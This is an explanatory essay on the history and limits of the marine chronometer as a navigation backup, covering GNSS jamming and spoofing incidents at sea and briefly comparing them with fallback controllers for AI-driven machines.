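# Keeping a simple backup beside a reliable system: the marine chronometer after radio and satellite navigation, and fallback controllers for AI

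## How did a clock tell a ship its position, and what makes something a backup?

A marine chronometer is a precise clock that keeps Greenwich time aboard ship so a navigator can work out longitude from the sky. John Harrison finished the first practical one in 1761, and ships still carried chronometers long after radio, and then satellites, offered other ways to find a position. People often cite the chronometer as a simple instrument that sailors wisely kept beside better electronics. Engineers who put AI in charge of machines face a similar choice. A controller that has learned from data may perform better than any hand-written program, and a simpler controller can stand ready to take over from it. The chronometer did less than people tend to assume, which affects whether it is a good model for that simpler controller.

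### Longitude as a difference in time

The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or 15 degrees an hour, so a place 15 degrees west of Greenwich has its noon an hour after Greenwich does. Anyone who knows the local time and the Greenwich time at the same instant can convert the difference into longitude. Navigators could get local time from the sun, and they carried a chronometer solely to keep Greenwich time.

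Suppose a navigator sees the sun reach its highest point of the day (local apparent noon) when a sundial at Greenwich would read 15:20. The ship's time is 3 hours 20 minutes behind Greenwich's. At 15 degrees an hour, that difference equals 50 degrees of longitude, and the ship is to the west because Greenwich had its noon first. The ship is somewhere on the 50° W meridian, which runs down the Atlantic east of Newfoundland and meets Brazil near the mouth of the Amazon.

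A chronometer runs at a steady rate and the sun does not, so the navigator has to correct for the difference. According to *Time*, a chapter in the US government's manual for navigators, sundial time ranges from about 14 minutes behind steady "mean" time in mid-February to 16 minutes 26 seconds ahead of it in early November. On that November date, the chronometer in the example would read 15:03:34, and the navigator would look up the 16 minutes 26 seconds in an almanac and add them. Someone who forgot to do so would place the ship more than four degrees too far east.

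For small errors the useful figure is four seconds. In four seconds the Earth turns through one minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree, and at the equator one minute of longitude is about one nautical mile (1,852 metres). The meridians draw together towards the poles, so the same error covers less ground at higher latitudes:

east–west error in nautical miles = (clock error in seconds ÷ 4) × cosine of the latitude

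At 60 degrees north or south the cosine is one half, and four seconds cost half a mile.

In practice, noon is a poor time to find longitude, because the sun's height hardly changes for some minutes around its peak, and one minute of uncertainty about the time means a quarter of a degree of uncertainty in longitude. Navigators came to prefer a method that also works at other hours. They assume a rough position, calculate how high the sun or a star should be from there at a recorded second, and compare that with its measured height at that second. Each minute of arc of difference puts the ship one nautical mile closer to or farther from the point on Earth directly beneath that body than they had assumed. This gives a line on the chart, with the ship somewhere along it. A second star in another part of the sky gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross.

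A clock alone does not give a position. Andrew Bray, in MySailing's *Sea going clockwork* (2015), says celestial navigation depends on four things: a sextant to measure heights above the horizon, an almanac giving the positions of the sun, moon, planets and stars at each moment, tables or a calculator for the trigonometry, and the exact time. Liubarets (2024), in *Celestial Navigation as the Emergency GNSS Backup*, adds other items, including a compass, plotting instruments and a chart or plotting sheet, and says a fix is impossible if any item is missing. That rule is a little too strict, since Liubarets also allows a smartphone to replace the stopwatch and the calculator. Neither list includes the weather, but the navigator needs a sky clear enough to see the celestial body and enough light to see the horizon under it, which for stars means a short period at dawn or dusk. Someone aboard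 also has to know how to do all this.

A fault anywhere in the set can sink a ship even when the clock runs perfectly. Bowditch's *American Practical Navigator* (2024), the current edition of the same government manual, reports that the leading navigation book of the 1790s treated 1800 as a leap year, which it was not. As a result, the sun's tabulated position for 1 March was wrong by 22 minutes of arc. Anyone who used the table to find latitude from the noon sun, a calculation that hardly needs a clock, got a latitude that was off by 22 nautical miles. The manual attributes the loss of at least two vessels to the error.

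### Rating a clock that drifts

No mechanical clock keeps perfect time, but a navigator can still use one whose error grows at a steady rate. "Rating" a chronometer means recording how many seconds it gains or loses each day, so that the navigator can correct for the accumulated error later. The crew set the clock roughly to Greenwich time after an overhaul and don't reset it until the next one, about three years later.

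*Time* gives the example of a chronometer that is 4 minutes 21 seconds fast at noon Greenwich time on 12 May and 4 minutes 25 seconds fast a little over six days later. It has gained four seconds, or about 0.6 seconds a day, so the navigator can predict that it will be 4 minutes 30 seconds fast eight and a half days after that. *Chronometer Error*, a US Navy training text, calls even a large accumulated error unimportant as long as the crew keep an accurate record of it. An erratic rate is more worrying, and Cult of Sea, a reference site for mariners, treats it as the sign of a defective instrument.

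Even a good mechanical chronometer can drift by half a second a day. Without the record, that becomes an error of 15 seconds after 30 days, or 3.75 nautical miles at the equator. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Uncorrected drift | Clock error | Error at the equator | Error at 60° latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds a day for 1 day | 0.5 seconds | 0.125 nautical miles (about 230 m) | about 115 m |
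| 0.5 seconds a day for 30 days | 15 seconds | 3.75 nautical miles | 1.9 nautical miles |
| 1.6 seconds a day for 100 days | 160 seconds | 40 nautical miles | 20 nautical miles |
| 1 second a day for 3 years | about 18 minutes | about 274 nautical miles | about 137 nautical miles |

Rating removes most of this error but never all of it. Navigators record the rate to the nearest tenth of a second a day, and the rounding alone can hide an error of a second and a half in a month, or nearly four tenths of a mile at the equator. A larger problem is that the rate itself changes as the oil thickens or the temperature varies. As MySailing's article points out, fixes therefore became less trustworthy the longer a ship had been at sea, and navigators took every chance to check the clock when they knew where they were.

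Satellite navigation is far more accurate than navigation by chronometer. *GPS Accuracy*, the US government's public explanation of its system, reports that a smartphone under open sky is typically accurate to within 4.9 metres. The month of uncorrected drift described above produces an error of nearly 7 kilometres, about 1,400 times as large. To match the phone, a navigator at the equator would need to know Greenwich time to about a hundredth of a second, and even that would not be enough, because a sextant sight from a moving deck is seldom accurate to much better than a mile. An error of a mile or two rarely matters in mid-ocean, but it makes a position useless for steering through a harbour entrance.

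### Radio time, Loran-C and GPS

Three technologies stand between Harrison's clock and the phone, and they did different things to it.

Radio time signals let officers correct for the chronometer's error at sea. Stations such as the American WWV broadcast audible ticks at exact seconds, so an officer who listens to them can record the clock's error immediately. Drift then builds up for only a day instead of months, as in the first row of the table rather than the third. The first broadcasts date from the early 1900s, but according to MySailing's article, sailors could reasonably expect to pick up a signal anywhere on the high seas only from the early 1940s.

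Loran-C let a ship find its position without observing the sky. Powerful stations on land sent out low-frequency radio pulses, and a receiver aboard calculated the ship's position from the differences in their arrival times. Ships used it widely from the 1970s until the first decade of this century, though only within range of the stations. A modernised form, eLoran, is accurate to about 10 metres with local corrections, according to *Resilient Position, Navigation and Timing (PNT)* (2023), a guideline from IALA, the international body for lighthouses, buoys and other aids to navigation.

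GPS is the American version of a global navigation satellite system (GNSS); Russia, China and the European Union run the others. A receiver times the signals from several satellites to measure its distance from each, which gives it its position and the exact time anywhere in the world. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up and their signals are extremely faint when they arrive, so it is fairly easy to drown them out (jamming) and possible, with more effort, to replace them with false ones that look genuine (spoofing).

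### Primary, backup and fallback

The primary system is the one people normally rely on, and a backup, loosely defined, is any second means they keep in reserve in case the primary fails. IALA's guideline uses narrower categories. A "redundant" system does everything the primary does, so the user can switch to it without changing procedure. A "backup" in the guideline's narrower sense keeps navigation going, but may do less and require new work from the crew. A "contingency" system lets a ship finish a manoeuvre safely, but may not be usable for long afterwards.

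The second chronometer that insurers required on some ships into the 1980s was redundant in this sense, although when two clocks disagree, the navigator cannot tell which is wrong. Celestial navigation on a ship that normally uses GPS is a backup even by the narrow definition, and Bowditch presents it as the alternative for when the electronics fail. The backup is the whole practice, of which the clock is only one part. The clock is now the easiest part to replace, since a cheap digital watch typically gains or loses less than a second a day. A shipping company that kept the chronometer but let its crews' sextant skills lapse would not have a usable backup.

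In AI systems, the part that needs a backup is usually the controller, which carries out actions such as turning the wheel, applying the brake or opening a valve. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data. A fallback controller is a backup that takes over when the primary cannot be trusted, and a separate component, the monitor, decides when that is. Often the fallback controller's only task is to bring the machine to a safe state, a condition it can be left in without serious harm, such as a car parked off the road. In IALA's terms, this is a contingency system. It provides much less than a sextant and clock, which a ship could use to cross the rest of the ocean.

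In a house with central heating, the primary system might be a learned controller, a thermostat that has learned the family's habits and runs the boiler. The fallback controller is a separate frost thermostat, a strip of two metals that bends as it cools and switches the boiler on at 5 degrees. A house at 5 degrees is uncomfortable, but its pipes do not burst. The safe state depends on the season. Turning the boiler off is safe in July, but in January the pipes could freeze, so a plain off switch would not work as a fallback.

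Then the power fails, the boiler stops, and neither thermostat can help. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables the primary and the backup together. In IALA's *Redundancy*, an old dictionary entry, an arrangement with several means to one end fails completely only when all of them have failed. That is true, but it is reassuring only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Even the chronometer can be affected by a common cause. *Time* names satellite receivers as the most accurate and readily available way for a vessel to check its chronometer. An officer who checks the clock against a spoofed signal will record a false error and carry the false time into every later star sight. The chapter recommends using more than one source of time, partly because of spoofing.

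The central question is whether a backup for an AI system can be cheap, simple and independent in the way a clock was. The clock met that standard only in part. When Nathaniel Bowditch, the manual's first author, went to sea in 1795, chronometers cost too much for the average ship. The mechanism was simple compared with a network of satellites, but it was useless without an almanac, a sextant and a trained officer. It ran without any outside signal, but somebody had to check it against one from time to time. Its job was also easier in one respect. A chronometer never had to steer the ship, and a ship in mid-ocean with its electronics dead could usually wait some hours for the sky to clear, whereas a fallback controller in a moving car has to act within seconds.

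## Was the chronometer really kept after radio, Loran and GPS?

Many ships sailed without a mechanical chronometer, and only some of those that carried one did so because the law required it. In the usual story, by contrast, ships had to carry one, and they kept it alongside radio and Loran-C until satellite navigation had proved reliable. Rooney, in *Quartz crystals in the captain's cabin*, a post on the Science Museum's blog, writes that every ship carried one from about 1810 to the 1980s. Those dates are about right for well-equipped ships, but the East Indiaman *Arniston* had no chronometer in 1815, when she ran ashore near the southern tip of Africa and 372 people died. The Royal Navy began to issue chronometers routinely only in about 1825.

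### Who had to carry one

The Merchant Shipping Act of 1894 required every British emigrant ship to carry at least one chronometer if bound for a place north of the equator, and at least two if bound south of it. A master who sailed without them risked a fine of up to £50. The Act probably required a second clock for southern voyages because passages to Australia and New Zealand were among the longest an emigrant could make. The second clock protected the ship if the first stopped, but helped less if one of the two began to keep the wrong time.

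Parliament put no such duty on cargo ships. The International Hydrographic Bureau's *Supply to Ships of Charts, Nautical Documents and Instruments* (1930), a survey of national rules by the body that coordinates sea charts, reprints a memorandum on the British position from the Board of Trade, the ministry then in charge of shipping. According to the memorandum, a cargo ship's master had a common-law duty to provide proper instruments, including chronometers and sextants, and an inquiry into an accident would take their absence into account. No regulation mentioned the sextant for any class of ship, so an emigrant ship could satisfy the 1894 Act with two chronometers but no sextant. Liubarets writes that the sextant was compulsory until GPS spread, but this was not true of British ships in 1930.

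Some countries were stricter. Denmark required a sextant and at least one chronometer on passenger ships that went beyond local waters, and a chronometer on other ships above 150 tons that traded with other continents. German rules of 1925, printed in the second part of the Bureau's *Supply to Ships of Charts, Nautical Documents and Instruments*, required one chronometer on steam and motor ships making long voyages. An approved expert had to clean and test it at least every three years and after any serious accident, and the ship had to keep the certificate aboard.

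Whether a ship had to carry a chronometer therefore depended on its flag, its trade and sometimes its tonnage. These requirements date from a time when the chronometer was still the normal way to carry Greenwich time across an ocean, so none of them is an example of a government insisting on an old instrument after a better one had arrived.

### Radio, and two wartime surpluses

Radio time signals ended much of the demand for new chronometers, but the First World War also contributed. British watchmakers built the instruments by elaborate methods that predated the factory. The design hardly changed, and the clocks lasted so long that owners seldom had to replace one. The war brought a final surge of orders, and afterwards Britain had far more chronometers than it needed, just as radio was giving ships another way to get Greenwich time.

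The surplus makes it harder to credit shipowners with foresight. An owner in the 1920s who already had a sound chronometer would have saved little beyond the price of a cleaning every few years by getting rid of it. Officers who could pick up a radio time signal used it to correct the chronometer, which then kept the time until the next star sight. In those years the clock worked together with radio and was not a backup to it.

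The Second World War produced another surplus. American firms had mostly assembled chronometers from European parts, a few hundred a year, and the war cut off the supply of parts. According to Anthony Gray Clocks' *Hamilton Marine Chronometer Model 21*, a dealer's history of the instrument, the US Naval Observatory had foreseen this and approached American watch companies in 1939. Two companies, Hamilton and Elgin, agreed to design a chronometer for mass production, but only Hamilton's met the Navy's standard. Its two prototypes, delivered on 27 February 1942, passed with an error of 1.55 seconds a day. Uncorrected, that would shift a ship's calculated position at the equator by about four tenths of a nautical mile each day.

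The orders that followed were larger than any the trade had seen. Royal Museums Greenwich's *3653*, the catalogue entry for a single Hamilton Model 21, traces it to a batch of 1,500 that the Observatory ordered in July 1942. Hamilton eventually made about 13,000. By the mid-1950s it could hardly sell them. Collectors who have traced the serial numbers estimate that 93% of one late batch went unsold. The US Navy still had Hamiltons aboard in the 1980s, but it was using up stock it had bought for the war.

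Production of mechanical chronometers continued for much longer in the Soviet Union. A Moscow factory took over the drawings of a standardised German wartime chronometer in 1949, and Soviet and later Russian workers built about 50,000 of them, the last in 1997. We can't tell from these figures how many went to sea, or whether officers treated them as primary or backup, but the US Navy may not have been the last user of the mechanical chronometer.

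### Quartz takes over

From the 1960s, makers began to replace the mainspring and balance wheel with electronics. A quartz clock counts the vibrations of a small battery-driven crystal. Rooney describes quartz chronometers of the 1970s and 1980s as more accurate than mechanical ones, though makers often put them in similar boxes. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Tuning-fork marine marine chronometer* describes another design, a Bulova instrument of about 1983 that ran on three linked tuning-fork movements. These were set 120 degrees apart to reduce their combined error, and the battery lasted about a year.

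In Britain, a quartz chronometer replaced the services' standard mechanical one in about 1980, according to CWC Addict's *Clocks*, a collector's page about a supplier to the Ministry of Defence. Surviving chronometers support this. The Hamilton at Greenwich has a label from the Ministry's Hydrographic Department, and so does a battery-powered quartz chronometer that the museum dates to 1980–1985 and says was used on Royal Navy ships. In 1985 the Ministry invited bids for its mechanical Hamiltons.

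The British forces sold their old backup clocks about five years after they began to issue better ones. GPS does not explain the sale, because it was still a test system in 1985. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Serial number*, the entry for the quartz clock, states that GPS had fully superseded chronometers by the late 1980s. American purchases show that "fully" is too strong.

### The US Navy in 1988

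The most cited example is the US Navy, which reportedly kept its Hamilton chronometers as backups to Loran-C until 1988, when it approved GPS as reliable and withdrew them. The most direct testimony is *In a world before GPS*, a post on an electronics forum by a restorer of marine chronometers. The restorer also dates the recall to 1988, after GPS had proved itself, and adds that the Navy had tried quartz clocks on three ships during the Second World War but disliked how they coped with vibration and salt.

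The post cites no order or other naval document. Some collectors date the Navy's sale to 1985 instead, but they may be confusing it with the British sale. The year 1988 is plausible because it fits what is known about the replacement clocks, but so far it rests on hearsay and needs a naval record to confirm it.

The reason given for the withdrawal is harder to accept. In 1988 GPS consisted of a handful of test satellites that could provide a position for only part of the day. The US Air Force launched the first operational satellite in February 1989 and declared the full system operational in 1995. A navy might well have decided by 1988 that GPS was going to work, but could not yet have relied on it around the clock.

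The Navy's training material suggests a different explanation. *Timepieces*, a page from an undated manual for sailors, names the quartz chronometer as the main source of time aboard ship. A later page, *Documenting Chronometer Error*, says the Navy had not yet approved GPS as the only reference for setting ship's time, but might do so soon. Sailors were instead to start a stopwatch on a radio time signal, compare each chronometer with the stopwatch, and record the error in a book. Each page of the book had room for three chronometers, enough to identify a faulty one by comparing it with the other two.

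The manual's missing date doesn't matter much, because the Hamilton gave way to another clock in either case. If the manual is older than 1988, quartz had already displaced the Hamilton as the main clock before GPS could have done so. If it is newer, the Navy still did not trust GPS alone for time after the supposed approval.

The Navy also kept buying chronometers. Windy City Watch Collector's *Marathon Marine Chronometer*, a dealer's listing, says the US government asked three companies, Marathon, Waltham and Timex, to develop a replacement for the Hamilton. Marathon designed its quartz model in the late 1980s, sold it under several contracts in the early 1990s, and delivered a last batch to the Navy in late 2003. A collector's post, *US Navy Waltham quartz chronometer Cir, 1991*, describes a Waltham as the Hamilton's replacement. Dealers and collectors have a reason to embellish, but the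 Marathon has "US Government" on its dial, and the dates in the two sources agree with each other and with the manual.

If the dealer is right, the Navy was still taking delivery of self-contained clocks fifteen years after it supposedly gave them up. Each ran on a single AA battery, with a capacitor to keep it going while a sailor changed the battery, so it needed neither the ship's power nor an outside signal. Each cost more than $1,500, although an ordinary digital watch keeps time well enough for star sights.

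"Backup to Loran-C" also needs qualifying, because it applies only within range of the Loran-C stations. Beyond that range, a sextant and clock were among the ship's ordinary means of finding a position, along with Transit, the Navy's first satellite system. The same Hamilton could be a backup off the coast of Virginia and part of the normal equipment in the South Pacific.

### What the rules require now

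Regulation 19 of chapter V of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) lists the minimum navigation equipment for most merchant ships. The list includes neither a chronometer nor a sextant. The table shows what *SOLAS Chapter V* required of new ships from 1 July 2002. The last column refers to a rule that, on ships of 500 gross tonnage and above, the failure of one piece of equipment should not leave the ship unable to perform that equipment's function.

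| Job | What every ship must have | Independent of any power supply? | Must survive one failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the ship's heading | A magnetic compass, or other means | Yes | Yes |
| Taking bearings of landmarks | A bearing device, or other means | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the planned route | Paper or electronic charts, with a backup if electronic | No | Yes |
| Finding position automatically | A satellite or land-based radio receiver, or other means | No | No |
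| Keeping exact time | Nothing listed | – | – |

The simple instrument the convention requires is therefore the magnetic compass, though another device that needs no power can replace it. For position, a single satellite receiver is enough. The 2002 rules also let older ships drop an old instrument when they fitted a new one. These ships had to fit a receiver for satellite or land-based signals by their first survey after July 2002, and from then on they no longer had to carry a radio direction finder, an earlier device for taking bearings of transmitters on shore.

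Ships of 150 gross tonnage and above, and all passenger ships, must also have a spare magnetic compass or other means of doing its job. *Unified Interpretations of SOLAS Chapter V*, guidance from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, allows the spare to be a gyrocompass, so the backup may be more complicated than the simple instrument it backs up. A gyrocompass finds true north with an electrically driven spinning wheel. It must have main and emergency power, plus a battery or similar source to keep it running during the switch between them. It must also be separate from the gyrocompass that ships of 500 gross tonnage and above already have to carry.

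A compass also needs looking after. The ship's steel pulls the needle away from magnetic north by an amount that changes with the heading, and the crew have to know that error, just as a navigator has to know a chronometer's rate. The ship insurer Gard says in *Maintenance adjustment magnetic compasses* that SOLAS sets no interval for adjusting the compass. Gard advises crews to determine the error at least once every watch at sea and, when possible, after any large change of course.

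A compass does not do a chronometer's job either. It gives a direction, which a navigator can combine with the last known position and the distance run since then to estimate the ship's current position. The estimate gets worse with time. A ship that makes 10 knots for a day on a heading one degree off ends up about four nautical miles to the side of its intended track, even without currents. A star sight can remove that error, but SOLAS does not require ships to carry what is needed to take one.

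Liubarets, who worked from a 2020 edition of the convention, likewise finds no sextant on the list and no regulation that requires all ships to carry a chronometer. A country can require more of ships under its own flag, as Denmark and Germany once did, but Liubarets names none that still requires a chronometer. Some shipping companies supply each new ship with a chronometer and two sextants anyway, while others buy only what the rules require. Owners may still choose to use a mechanical chronometer, and *Time*, the chapter from the American navigators' manual, tells their crews to begin daily radio checks at least three days before sailing.

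SOLAS does not bind navies or other government ships, which make their own rules about clocks. It only encourages them to comply as closely as they can, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* (2025), British guidance on the chapter. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Navigation Standards Manual* (2020) states: "There is no longer a requirement to carry chronometers onboard." Crews may time their sights with an electronic clock set by GPS or by WWVH, a government time broadcast from Hawaii. The Coast Guard still expects crews of its larger ships to stay proficient in celestial navigation, and the U.S. Navy still counts it as a backup. If the GPS signal fails, a clock already set by it will keep running, much as a chronometer did after leaving port.

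### The history, corrected

| Ships | Clock they kept | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| British emigrant ships | One or two chronometers, by law | From 1894; the rule still stood in 1930 |
| British cargo ships | A chronometer, under the master's general duty | No statute in 1930 |
| Royal Navy | Mechanical, then quartz from about 1980 | Mechanical clocks up for sale in 1985 |
| US Navy | Mechanical, then quartz | Mechanical to about 1988, on weak evidence; quartz purchases to 2003 |
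| US Coast Guard | A chronometer, by its own rule | Rule gone by 2020 |
| Merchant ships under SOLAS | None required | Some owners still supply one |

Very few of these ships carried a mechanical chronometer as a required backup. Where the law required a chronometer, it was still the primary timekeeper. Mechanical chronometers served as backups mainly in navies, from the spread of Loran-C until the 1980s, and those navies were drawing on wartime stock. The navies replaced them with battery-powered quartz clocks, which the US Navy was still buying, at $1,500 each, when GPS had been fully operational for eight years. That purchase is better evidence of deliberate caution than anything in the mechanical chronometer's history.

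## What did ships fall back on when satellite navigation was disrupted?

When satellite positions became unreliable in 2025 and 2026, crews near land fell back on radar, binoculars and the depth sounder, and some ships stopped or stayed in port. Accounts of these incidents hardly mention the sextant. Satellite navigation had served shipping well for about three decades, and the satellites kept working throughout. The disruption came from people transmitting on the same frequencies, which the satellites' reliability could not prevent.

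### The Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula, narrows to 21 miles, and 130 to 150 ships pass through it on an average day. Crews were already reporting more GPS interference than usual on 5 February 2026, according to the Joint Maritime Information Center's *JMIC Information Note #128* (2026), a naval warning to shipping. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Within two weeks, interference had affected thousands of vessels, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, and commercial traffic through the strait had nearly stopped, partly because of rocket and drone attacks.

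The interference eased and then picked up again in May, though Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) put it below the level of the war's first weeks. On 17 November, Harding (2026) reported in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that jamming was still affecting ships, up to 1,000 a day, and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional techniques.

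Iran was probably not the only source of the interference. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas who built an early civilian spoofer, told Scientific American he was "quite certain" that Iran was behind the spoofing in the strait. But Lloyd's List reported that both sides were jamming and spoofing, and that neighbouring countries had switched on their own defences against drones. Some of the interference that endangered ships was therefore a side effect of drone defence, and the countries using it had little reason to stop.

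Crews could find their own position more easily than they could tell where other ships were. Humphreys says an experienced crew will know something is wrong when the screen shows the ship circling on dry land. They can then use binoculars, match the shoreline to the chart, and use the radar without its GPS feed. But ships broadcast their position, course and speed to each other through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which takes those figures from each ship's own GPS receiver. A captain in the strait could see hundreds of ships in the wrong places on the screen, and a supertanker needs kilometres to slow down or turn. A sextant would not have helped, because it gives only the position of the navigator's own ship. Radar does show other ships, but not their names or where they are heading next.

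Crews often had a phone or tablet with a better satellite receiver than the ship's. Humphreys estimates that the receivers on many ships are about 15 years out of date. Some use only one frequency from one satellite system, while a phone can use several frequencies and several systems. But he warns that if a crew had a collision while relying on a tablet the insurer had not approved, the insurer would probably refuse to pay.

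Sometimes ships had to stop. Qatar suspended all navigation in its waters on 4 October 2025, citing GPS problems, according to Freight News' *UKMTO warns of AIS jamming in Red Sea region*. Two days later it let ships move again in daylight, but told fishing boats and pleasure craft to stay within 12 nautical miles of the shore and return before sunset.

### An hour off Long Beach

On the night of 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach in California radioed traffic controllers that they had lost GPS. Haley and Goward (2026) reconstructed the event from ship, aircraft and shore records in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*. The disruption lasted about an hour and covered an area more than 100 miles across. One container ship's AIS briefly reported a speed of over 100 knots, and another vessel's AIS went silent for nearly an hour. All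 the ships reached port safely.

The likely cause was an American GPS test. The local harbour safety committee reached that view within a week, and Haley and Goward agree, though they say the data are inconclusive. The Coast Guard publishes a schedule of such tests every month, but Haley and Goward suspect that many mariners had not read it, because interference is rare in American waters.

The incident is weak evidence that ships can cope without GPS, because the night was clear and the worst of the position jumps lasted only a few minutes. Haley was a harbour pilot at Long Beach for 32 years, and Goward heads a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, so both are inclined to read it as a warning. Their concern about the location is reasonable, because several of the ships were close together in a shipping lane, where a crew busy with a failing display has less attention for the ship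 ahead.

### Why a false signal is worse than none

Arora (2026), writing for the ship insurer UK P&I Club, considers spoofing more hazardous than jamming because a spoofed receiver keeps showing a position, often with no alarm, and the crew must notice for themselves that it disagrees with another source. A jammed receiver usually shows that it has no position. The electronic chart sounds an alarm, and the officer on watch knows to find the position another way.

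Jamming and spoofing often come together. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Yachting Monthly that powerful jamming first makes the receiver lose the real satellites. The receiver then searches for anything that resembles a satellite signal, finds the spoofer's, which is stronger than the jamming, and calculates a position from it. Most current receivers do not check whether the signal is genuine.

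A more careful attacker can avoid the interruption. *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)* (2025), a guide from the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO, describes a "carry-off" attack, in which the attacker first transmits false signals in step with the real ones, then slowly raises the power until the receiver follows the false signals. The attacker starts to shift the position only after that, so the crew see no gap or jump. INTERTANKO regards spoofing that is meant to go unnoticed as military-grade technology.

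Most spoofing that ships have reported is much cruder. In June 2025 the supertanker *Nissos Nikouria* disappeared from its own navigation screen in the Persian Gulf, while its managers ashore saw it on a hilltop near an Iranian gas field. The captain knew at once what was happening, according to Bloomberg Government's *Electronic Warfare Crashes Global Shipping's Navigation Systems* (2025). A false position two miles off would be much more dangerous, because nobody would have a reason to question it.

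### Two groundings in the Red Sea

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground on 10 May 2025 on its way to Jeddah. Other vessels in the Red Sea had reported several hours of GPS interference the day before. The shipping news site gCaptain published an analysis by the tracking company Pole Star Global that pointed to false position data. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* adds that the ship's owner had not confirmed this. Tracking companies work from the signals a ship sends out, so they can show that its reported position was wrong, but not what the officers on the bridge saw or did about it.

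A second case comes from the insurer Gard, which supplied it for The Nautical Institute's *GNSS disruption* (2025) without naming the ship or giving a date. The ship lost its GPS signal in the Red Sea, and the crew switched the electronic chart to an estimated position. In this mode the chart carries the last known position forward by dead reckoning (an estimate from course and speed), sometimes with an allowance for wind and current. Hours later the crew noticed an odd colour in the water and took it for seaweed, but it was coral. The ship hit it at 11.3 knots, damaging its bottom plating and ballast tanks. The ship's flag state then checked a separate tracking system and found that the ship's real position was more than 40 nautical miles from the one on the chart.

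Dead reckoning alone probably didn't produce an error that large within hours. At 11.3 knots, a one-degree compass error would take more than eight days to put a ship 40 miles off its track, and a two-knot current would take 20 hours. The fallback the crew switched to took its starting position from the system that had failed, and that position was probably already false when the display began dead reckoning from it.

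A sextant might have saved this ship. The crew had no landmarks to take bearings from, but they had several hours, and even a rough sextant reading of the sun would probably have revealed a 40-mile error.

In Gard's other example, a ship was ready to leave a Red Sea port when its GPS showed it inland, in a desert. The master judged it unsafe to sail and stayed in port. The interference lasted more than a week. Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, but the ship's owners and the charterers who had hired it disputed the delay at length.

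### How one fault reaches every screen

A false position usually spreads from the receiver to a ship's other equipment. In May 2022 the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* came within 200 metres of a reef in Australia's Great Barrier Reef after one of its three GPS units began to give wrong positions. The cause was probably a faulty antenna, and jamming was not involved. According to *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction*, gCaptain's summary of the official investigation, the error appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and AIS. Their positions matched because they came from the same source. The ship had two other receivers, but nobody was checking the position by other means, and the crew, the pilot and the traffic controllers ashore all missed the error.

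The Royal Institute of Navigation surveyed mariners and other specialists about interference for a report it published in January 2026. Of 271 respondents, 212 had experienced it. The table gives some of the results, as reported in Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf*.

| Equipment | What it takes from GNSS | Respondents reporting an effect |
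|---|---|---|
| AIS | The position, course and speed it broadcasts | 75% |
| Electronic chart | Where to draw the ship | 70% |
| Radar | Position, for charts and AIS targets laid over the picture | 51% |
| Distress and safety systems | Position and time for distress messages | 35% |
| Clocks on equipment required by SOLAS | Time | 7% |

These percentages are useful mainly for comparing kinds of equipment. They do not describe shipping in general, because 61% of the respondents worked with tankers, many of which trade in the Gulf.

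Radar comes third, although it finds the range and bearing of an object from its own echoes and needs no satellite. The features manufacturers have added to the display cause the trouble. Mariners discussing the Institute's report in a forum thread, *The Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety*, advise officers to learn how to strip the display back to plain radar. Some small vessels also take their heading from a satellite compass. One contributor reports that when their vessel lost this heading in a narrow channel, the radar picture began to rotate, the autopilot stopped working, and every device in the wheelhouse sounded an alarm.

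Satellites also set modern ships' clocks and, according to the European Space Agency, help calibrate gyrocompasses. When the signal is disrupted, a clock can therefore go wrong at the same time as the ship's position reading, and spoil any star sight taken to check it. INTERTANKO tells crews to check every GNSS-dependent clock once the signal returns, and some clocks in the Institute's survey had to be reset by hand.

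In RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026), Captain Ivana-Maria Carionni-Burnett, who chairs the Institute's maritime group, argues that traditional navigation cannot solve the problem while satellite receivers are "baked in" to a ship's critical systems. She is right that a good fix from two landmarks does not stop a distress beacon from transmitting a false position. Safety4Sea (2026) reports that the Institute wants manufacturers to remove satellite connections that equipment does not need, including the one to the ship's clock. About a third of the mariners surveyed wanted a way to isolate GNSS from their other systems, since a second source of position would not by itself stop GNSS from feeding them.

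### What crews are told to use

Official bodies, insurers and professional associations give much the same advice. Crews should measure the range and bearing of the coast by radar, take visual bearings of landmarks, compare the depth under the ship with the depth on the chart, and keep a dead-reckoning position. Near the shore they can also use parallel indexing. They draw a line on the radar screen at a chosen distance from a fixed object, then steer to keep the object's echo on the line. This lets them see whether the ship is drifting towards danger, even if they don't know its latitude or longitude.

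| Guidance | Radar, landmarks, depth, dead reckoning | Sextant | Slow or stop the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERTANKO | Yes | One item, with conditions | Yes |
| The Nautical Institute | Yes | One word in a list | Yes |
| UK Hydrographic Office (2025), with the insurer Shipowners' Club | Yes | No | Yes |
| Arora, for UK P&I Club | Yes | No | No |

Celestial navigation is a very small part of the fallback. INTERTANKO lists eleven ways to detect interference, and the tenth is star or sun sights, for use in deep water and good weather "if the vessel is equipped with a sextant". Its list of what to do after the crew find interference doesn't include them. INTERTANKO has also proposed a new international training standard for navigating without GNSS. The proposed methods are dead reckoning in deep water and radar or visual fixes near the coast.

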